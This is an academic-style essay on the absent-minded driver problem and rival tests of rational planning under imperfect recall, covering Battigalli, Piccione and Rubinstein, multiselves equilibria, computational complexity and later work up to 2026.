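Aumann, Hart and Perry wanted to show that one example, the absent-minded driver, is not paradoxical. Battigalli wanted a test for any finite decision problem, and he drew most of his argument from problems without absentmindedness. This difference matters when a plan prevents the agent from reaching some information sets, which cannot happen to the driver.

Suppose an agent can take 1 now, or wait and then choose between 0 and 5. If she expects that she would choose 0 after waiting, the one-action test accepts a plan to take 1. Battigalli warned that the one-action approach can support completely irrational plans like this one, even when the agent forgets nothing. He noted that its defenders did not have to deal with the problem because their example had a single information set. His own test rejects the plan because under it she can count on choosing 5 if she waits.

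### Piccione and Rubinstein's replies

Piccione and Rubinstein called Aumann, Hart and Perry's assumptions "possible and even plausible" but saw no compelling reason to treat them as the only way to understand the problem. Aumann, Hart and Perry had dismissed the idea that the driver controls her action at a later intersection as a "mysterious psychic process". Piccione and Rubinstein asked by what mysterious process she concludes that a change now is a single event and gives no evidence about what she will do when the same circumstances arise again.

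This is a fair question, especially since Aumann, Hart and Perry's own second premise is that the same reasoning applies at both intersections. They can reply that a driver with the plan p = 2/3 considers a change at one intersection, finds that it gains her nothing, and so has no new decision to repeat at the next. But this reply works only if she is right to consider the change in isolation, which Piccione and Rubinstein dispute.

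Battigalli's account of plans gives a better reason, although he did not apply it to this dispute. If the driver departs from her plan at the first intersection and reaches the second, she finds nothing there that the plan did not lead her to expect. She cannot remember departing, so she has only the old plan to follow. This explains why a decision to change course at one intersection would not carry over to the next, though it does not rule out her repeating the reasoning that made her depart.

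Aumann, Hart and Perry had also complained that their opponents had yet to give an explicit scenario that displays a paradox. Piccione and Rubinstein replied that nobody could produce the barber whose customers are exactly the people who never shave themselves, either. They thought they had supplied a scenario if it only had to include the driver's way of reasoning. But if her reasoning also had to follow from assumptions that guarantee consistent behaviour, then by definition no scenario could display a paradox.

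Aumann, Hart and Perry had set aside the version of the puzzle without a random device as not particularly interesting. Piccione and Rubinstein objected to this too, because they thought that version the purest form of the paradox. The one-action test does not resolve it, since no plan passes. The best plan is always to continue, which gets the driver 1, but exiting just this once still seems to be worth 2. Always exiting fails too, because continuing once would take her from the first intersection to the second exit and a payoff of 4.

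The slope explains why. At p = 1 it is 4 − 6 = −2, and dividing by two visits gives −1, the difference between 1 and 2. The test correctly shows that she would do better by continuing a little less often, but her only alternative is to exit every time, which is worse.

A best plan without randomisation need not create the difficulty. In another example by Piccione and Rubinstein, the agent may use a random device but does best without one. She chooses L or R at two successive points that she cannot tell apart, then chooses again without knowing what she did before. Choosing L throughout gives her 1, the sequence L, R, R gives her 3, and every other sequence gives her 0. The best plan is L throughout. At one of the first two points, she thinks she is equally likely to be at either, so choosing R from now on seems to be worth 1/2 × 3 = 1.5, and the plan fails the standard test. But if she can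 change only her present action, R is worth 0, because she will choose L at the end. The plan therefore passes the one-action test. It also passes Battigalli's, since the plan reaches the information set where she makes the final choice.

His theorem that every optimal strategy passes the test therefore holds for this agent, but it assumes that agents can randomise. Without absentmindedness, randomising never helps, so the assumption makes no difference. But if an absent-minded driver cannot randomise, the best available plan fails Battigalli's test as well.

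## From 1998 to 2026: how the one-action test was adopted and disputed

After 1997, most work on forgetful decision makers used the one-action test, which Battigalli shares with Aumann, Hart and Perry. Few authors adopted his addition to it, the agent's freedom to replan whatever her plan rules out. The test became popular because it restores an equilibrium in games with several players, where imperfect recall can leave none. This reason has little to do with the driver's puzzle.

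### A driver and a policeman

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only her own strategy. Every finite game with perfect recall has such an equilibrium in behavioural strategies. Lambert and colleagues show how this fails under imperfect recall with an absent-minded driver who is fleeing from a policeman. He waits either at the first exit or on the highway beyond both exits. A camera at the second exit means that he always catches her there. Escaping is worth 1 to her and −1 to him, and both get 0 if he catches her. If she continues with probability p and he waits at the first exit with probability q, her expected payoff is

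p²q + (1 − p)(1 − q).

This curve bends upwards as p varies, so she does best at one end, by always exiting or always continuing. But if she always does the same thing, the policeman will wait in the right place, and she will want to switch. The game therefore has no Nash equilibrium in behavioural strategies.

Under perfect recall, every perfect equilibrium, which has to survive small mistakes, is a sequential equilibrium, and every sequential equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium. Lambert and colleagues credit the economist Jude Kline with showing that neither relationship holds in general under imperfect recall.

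Their remedy is to let a player reconsider only her immediate action. They define "multiselves" versions of four standard concepts on this basis and prove that every finite game has a multiselves perfect equilibrium. Any such equilibrium also satisfies the other three definitions, which are successively weaker. Under perfect recall, each version coincides with the original concept.

In the game with the policeman, the one-action test gives two equilibria. In one, the driver continues with probability 0.618 and the policeman waits at the first exit with probability 0.447. The policeman is indifferent because the driver is as likely to take the first exit as to pass both. For the driver, continuing is worth 0.276 less than exiting when she is at the first intersection, and 0.447 more when she is at the second. She reaches the second on 61.8% of trips, so the gain and the loss cancel out.

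This equilibrium gives her 0.382, but against the same strategy by the policeman she would get 0.553 by always exiting and 0.447 by always continuing. Her payoff curve is flat at p = 0.618 because that is its minimum. In the other equilibrium, she always takes the first exit and the policeman always waits there. She gets 0, and continuing once would not help because she would then take the exit with the camera. The one-action test guarantees an equilibrium here only because it accepts strategies that are poor replies to the other player's strategy.

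Lambert and colleagues' multiselves sequential equilibrium extends one of Battigalli's concepts, the modified multiselves sequential equilibrium, to several players. They did not extend constrained time consistency, and doing so in the obvious way would bring back the existence problem. Suppose the driver can surrender for 0.45 before reaching the highway:

- If she plans to surrender, her plan rules out the highway, so the constrained test lets her replan everything she would do there. One of the two pure strategies always gives her at least 0.5, so she should not surrender.
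- If she plans to drive on, the highway is relevant and she can change only one action at a time. The two equilibria there give her 0.382 and 0, so she should surrender.

Mixing the two does not help, because the highway is then still relevant and worth less than 0.45, so no plan passes. This cannot happen with a single agent, because some strategy is ex ante optimal and every such strategy passes Battigalli's test.

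### How hard it is to find a good plan

Computer scientists have taken up these questions partly because AI designers sometimes make their systems forgetful on purpose. Tewolde, Zhang, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Imperfect-Recall Games*, mention poker programs that discard unimportant details of the past to analyse the present more finely, and a driving assistant that has to judge a driver's skill but is not allowed to store information about that driver.

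They compare the optimum with two kinds of multiselves equilibrium. The causal kind corresponds to the one-action test with frequency beliefs. In the evidential kind, the agent may change her behaviour at all visits to one information set together, while keeping her behaviour at other information sets fixed.

For a single agent, deciding whether any strategy reaches a given expected payoff is NP-complete, even with some allowance for error, so computer scientists do not expect to find a method that is fast in every case. Finding a strategy that approximately passes the one-action test is easier, and takes polynomial time if the required precision is moderate. With several players, deciding whether a Nash equilibrium exists is harder than both of these problems. A causal equilibrium always exists, and finding one approximately is about as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an ordinary game.

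An agent who settles for such an equilibrium may get far less than she could. In one of Tewolde and colleagues' examples, a driver faces three intersections that look alike and gets 6 at the third exit and nothing anywhere else. If she continues with probability p at each intersection, her expected payoff is 6p²(1 − p), which is highest at p = 2/3, where it is 8/9. Always exiting gets her 0, but it also passes the one-action test, however large the prize is. Since she always exits, she knows that she is at the first intersection, and if she continued once, she would leave at the second exit and still get nothing.

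The evidential version rejects that plan because it lets the driver change what she does at all three intersections together. It doesn't help when the choices belong to different information sets. Tewolde and colleagues describe a footballer who chooses a side before the whistle, forgets it, and chooses again before kicking. She can score only if the two choices match. If the goalkeeper is removed, and a goal on the left is worth 1, a goal on the right 100, and a mismatch 0, then choosing left twice passes both versions, because changing either choice alone gives 0. It also passes Battigalli's test, because the plan reaches both choices.

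### A bargainer who loses track of the deadline

*Bargaining with Absentmindedness*, by the economist Cole Wittbrodt (2026), applies the one-action test to negotiations. In each round, a proposer offers one of two deals, and a respondent accepts or rejects it. The proposer prefers one deal and the respondent the other. If they reach the deadline without agreement, both get 0. The respondent cannot tell which round it is. Wittbrodt also means this to cover cases other than forgetting, such as a committee that knows the date but has a mandate that makes no distinction between early and late offers.

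If the respondent remembered everything, she would accept any offer in the last round, and the proposer would get what she wants immediately. An absent-minded respondent may reject the last offer because she thinks more could follow. Wittbrodt follows Aumann, Hart and Perry in assuming that the respondent takes her behaviour in later rounds as given when she decides.

Suppose there are two rounds, each side values its preferred deal at 2 and the other at 1, and waiting does not reduce these values. In one equilibrium, the proposer offers her own preferred deal in the first round and each deal with probability 1/2 in the second. The respondent accepts the proposer's preferred deal with probability 1/2. When the respondent receives that offer, she believes with probability 4/5 that it is the first round. Rejecting is worth 5/4 in the first round, because she may get her own preferred deal in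 the second, and 0 in the second round. Her expected value from rejecting is therefore 4/5 × 5/4 = 1, the same as from accepting.

Half the time they agree at once, three times in eight they agree in the second round, and one time in eight they reach no deal. A respondent who had to set her probability of accepting in advance would also choose 1/2. Wittbrodt shows that the one-action test and advance commitment match in general in this model. They do not match in the case of the driver fleeing from the policeman.

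### When information sets do not partition the decision points

Piccione and Rubinstein proved that every ex ante optimal strategy passes the one-action test. Their proof assumes that information sets partition the decision points, so that each point belongs to exactly one set. In *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver* (2003), the economist Oliver Board dropped this assumption and constructed a problem in which an ex ante optimal strategy fails the test. Board also showed that an agent with more information may do worse than one with less.

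A simple variant of the driver's problem shows how the theorem can fail. Suppose the driver always recognises the second intersection, but at the first she cannot rule out that she is at the second. The first exit is now worth 3, the second 4 and the motel 1. Her best plan is to continue at the first intersection and exit at the second, which gets her 4 for certain.

With frequency beliefs, she thinks at the first intersection that she is equally likely to be at either one. Continuing seems to be worth 1/2 × 4 + 1/2 × 1 = 2.5, and exiting 1/2 × 3 + 1/2 × 4 = 3.5. She therefore wants to exit, which would get her only 3. Her mistake is to consider what this decision would achieve at the second intersection, where she would know her position and decide separately.

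Battigalli's theorem depends on the same assumption about information sets. The best plan here reaches both intersections, so his test would give the driver no extra freedom, and the plan would fail it too.

### Choosing a strategy in advance

Halpern and Pass avoid most of the dispute by asking what a player should choose before the game. In their main concept, she commits to a strategy that is optimal from the start and stays optimal even at points she does not expect to reach. Any alternative she considers must be a strategy for the whole game, so she must act the same way at points she cannot tell apart.

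In the problem with the forgotten chance move, this rules out the change that caused the trouble. An agent who planned to go down only after r, and then choose Right, cannot count on choosing Left after l while still choosing Right after r. Battigalli rules out the same change because the agent has no reason to expect that she will choose Left. The two approaches differ on plans that are not optimal. In Battigalli's version of the problem, the best plan is worth 4, but a plan worth 3.5 also passes his test. Halpern and Pass's concept would rule out that plan, because a better strategy was available at the outset.

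In the 2016 conference version of their paper, Halpern and Pass wrote that their approach suits players who choose an algorithm and lose utility for its complexity. Someone who writes a program with little memory has to decide its behaviour in advance, so the question of preferences partway through its run need not arise.

They also let players randomise before the game as well as during it. The driver fleeing from the policeman could toss a fair coin at the start to decide between always exiting and always continuing. If the policeman also chooses his position by a fair coin, neither can gain by changing, and she gets 1/2 instead of 0.382. But she has to remember the toss while driving. Tewolde and colleagues leave out such strategies because they "would imply a form of memory".

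A driver who cannot commit herself might instead redo, at every intersection, the calculation she made at the bar. The formula 4p − 3p² does not depend on where she thinks she is, so she would get p = 2/3 each time. If she had no random device, she would continue, although no plan then passes the one-action test. On Aumann, Hart and Perry's road with three intersections, she would choose p = 0 and avoid the two inferior plans that the test accepts.

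This is a better way of choosing a plan than either the one-action test or Battigalli's. But it does not explain what is wrong with the driver's reasoning when exiting or changing her odds seems worth more, which is what Piccione and Rubinstein wanted to know. It can also fail when several plans are equally good, as in Halpern and Pass's symmetrical version of the forgotten chance move, where the agent needs to remember which plan she chose.

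### Continuing with probability 0.53

The philosopher Silvia Milano and the economist Andrés Perea think that the driver should change her odds on the road. Their paper *Rational updating at the crossroads* (2023) offers two models of her situation.

In the first, absent-mindedness means driving past an exit without noticing it. The driver decides whether to leave at any exit she notices. If she misses each exit independently with probability a, planning to leave is worth 4a(1 − a) + a², the same formula as before with her lapses in place of the random device. She should plan to leave if a is between 1/3 and 1. When she notices an exit, she learns that she will not miss both. This does not change her decision, because if she missed both she would end up at the motel whatever she had planned. This model has no inconsistency, but it no longer describes a driver who sees every intersection and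 cannot tell which one she is at.

The second model keeps the original story but divides time into two periods. In the second period, the driver is either at the second intersection or on the road from the first exit. When she sees an intersection, she can rule out having taken the first exit. Milano and Perea therefore argue that she does learn something new on the road. Ordinary updating gives her a probability of 1/(1 + p) of being at the first intersection, the same as with frequency beliefs.

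They then have her choose the p that maximises

(8p − 6p²) / (1 + p),

which is √(7/3) − 1, or about 0.53. Piccione and Rubinstein's driver kept her belief about her position fixed while she considered new odds for this intersection and any later one. Here the belief changes along with the odds, as though her choice also settled what she did at an earlier intersection. Milano and Perea defend this by arguing that the driver at one intersection and the driver at the other are the same person reasoning in the same way. They note that Schwarz reached the same figure in a paper of 2015 by using evidential decision theory, which evaluates an act by what one should expect on learning that one has chosen it.

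The formula gives the average payoff per arrival at an intersection. Each trip past the first exit counts twice in this average, although the driver collects its payoff only once. Changing p from 2/3 to 0.53 raises the average from 1.6 to 1.67 but lowers her expected payoff per trip from 1.33 to 1.28. Milano and Perea themselves accept that she should choose 2/3 if she must commit to a choice before leaving.

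Their other argument is that only their solution protects her from bets that guarantee a loss. Suppose she plans p = 2/3 and believes, both at the bar and on the road, that she has a 2/3 chance of avoiding the first exit. A bookmaker can then offer her two kinds of bet:

- At the bar, she wins $2 if she avoids the first exit and loses $3.50 if she takes it.
- At each intersection, she loses $1.25 if she avoids the first exit and wins $3 if she takes it.

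Each bet has an expected gain of about 17 cents by her own beliefs, so she accepts them all. But she loses 50 cents overall whether or not she takes the first exit. If she avoids it, she wins $2 and loses $1.25 twice. If she takes it, she loses $3.50 and wins $3.

With frequency beliefs, she would put her chance of avoiding the first exit at 3/5 × 2/3 + 2/5 = 4/5 when she is at an intersection, and would refuse the second kind of bet. Milano and Perea prove that she is safe from all such pairs of bets exactly when her odds of avoiding the first exit are twice as high on the road as at the bar. With p = 2/3, her odds are 2 to 1 at the bar and, with frequency beliefs, 4 to 1 on the road, so she is safe without changing her plan. The theorem restricts what she may believe but gives no reason to prefer 0.53 to 2/3.

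Milano and Perea's argument about bets itself assumes the same limited control as the one-action test. When the driver considers a bet at an intersection, they count only the gain from accepting it there, because the driver has "no immediate control over his betting decision at the other time period". They do not explain why the driver should have such control over the driving decision at the other intersection.

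Economists have also studied in the laboratory how people behave in this situation. In one treatment, they overloaded participants with mental work to make them lose track. In another, they randomly matched participants' decisions with the decision points in the information set. Choices were time inconsistent in every treatment. People may therefore depart from their plans as Piccione and Rubinstein's driver would like to, but the experiments do not show whether they have good reason to.

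### Information, memory and plans in Battigalli's later work

Battigalli had answered the artillery objection by pointing to what the agent can remember under the information sets. Battigalli and Generoso later proposed describing information and memory separately. They first list the messages each player receives under the rules of the game, then specify what she remembers of those messages and of her own actions. An ordinary information set combines the two, so it does not show whether a player was never told something or has forgotten it.

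In their version of the driver's problem, he receives the message "You are at a crossing" at both intersections. By the second, he has received it twice and chosen to continue in between, so the rules alone would let him tell the intersections apart. He is absent-minded only because he remembers nothing but the latest message. A driver who remembered what kinds of thing had happened, but not how often or in what order, would still know at the second intersection that he had already continued.

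Battigalli and Generoso prove that a suitable combination of messages and memory can produce any standard arrangement of information sets, including those with absentmindedness. One could therefore use their framework to specify whether an agent forgets a situation report but remembers the order she drew from it. Their subject is how to describe a game, and they do not apply the framework to the dispute of 1997, cite Battigalli's earlier paper, or ask which plans an agent has reason to keep.

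*Beliefs, Plans, and Perceived Intentions in Dynamic Games* (Battigalli and De Vito, 2021) is closer to the old argument. It treats a plan as a player's beliefs about her own behaviour, separate from what she actually does. A player can therefore depart from her plan, and others can wonder whether an unexpected move was a mistake or part of a different plan. A rational player plans optimally and then acts as planned. She plans by working backwards from the end of the game, choosing at each point the best action given what she expects to do afterwards. Battigalli and De Vito justify this by saying that players "can only (irreversibly) choose actions, rather than strategies".

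One of their examples resembles Battigalli's argument about the forgotten chance move. Ann can stay out of a game with Bob, or enter and then choose C or M. She is fairly confident at the start that Bob will make the choice that favours C, but she expects to lose that confidence if she enters, and would then choose M. So she stays out, although she would like to commit to entering and choosing C. Like Battigalli's agent after l, she cannot count on herself to choose later against the beliefs she will have by then.

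Ann's problem comes from how she revises her beliefs about Bob, not from forgetting. Battigalli and De Vito assume that players observe all past actions, and extend part of their analysis to other games with perfect recall. If a player's beliefs about others also change as probability theory requires, and are independent of her beliefs about herself, checking one action at a time is enough to find a plan that is optimal as a whole. They do not discuss constrained time consistency or cite the paper that introduced it. Their definition makes precise the idea of a plan that Battigalli relied on in 1997, but they apply it only to players who remember what they have done.
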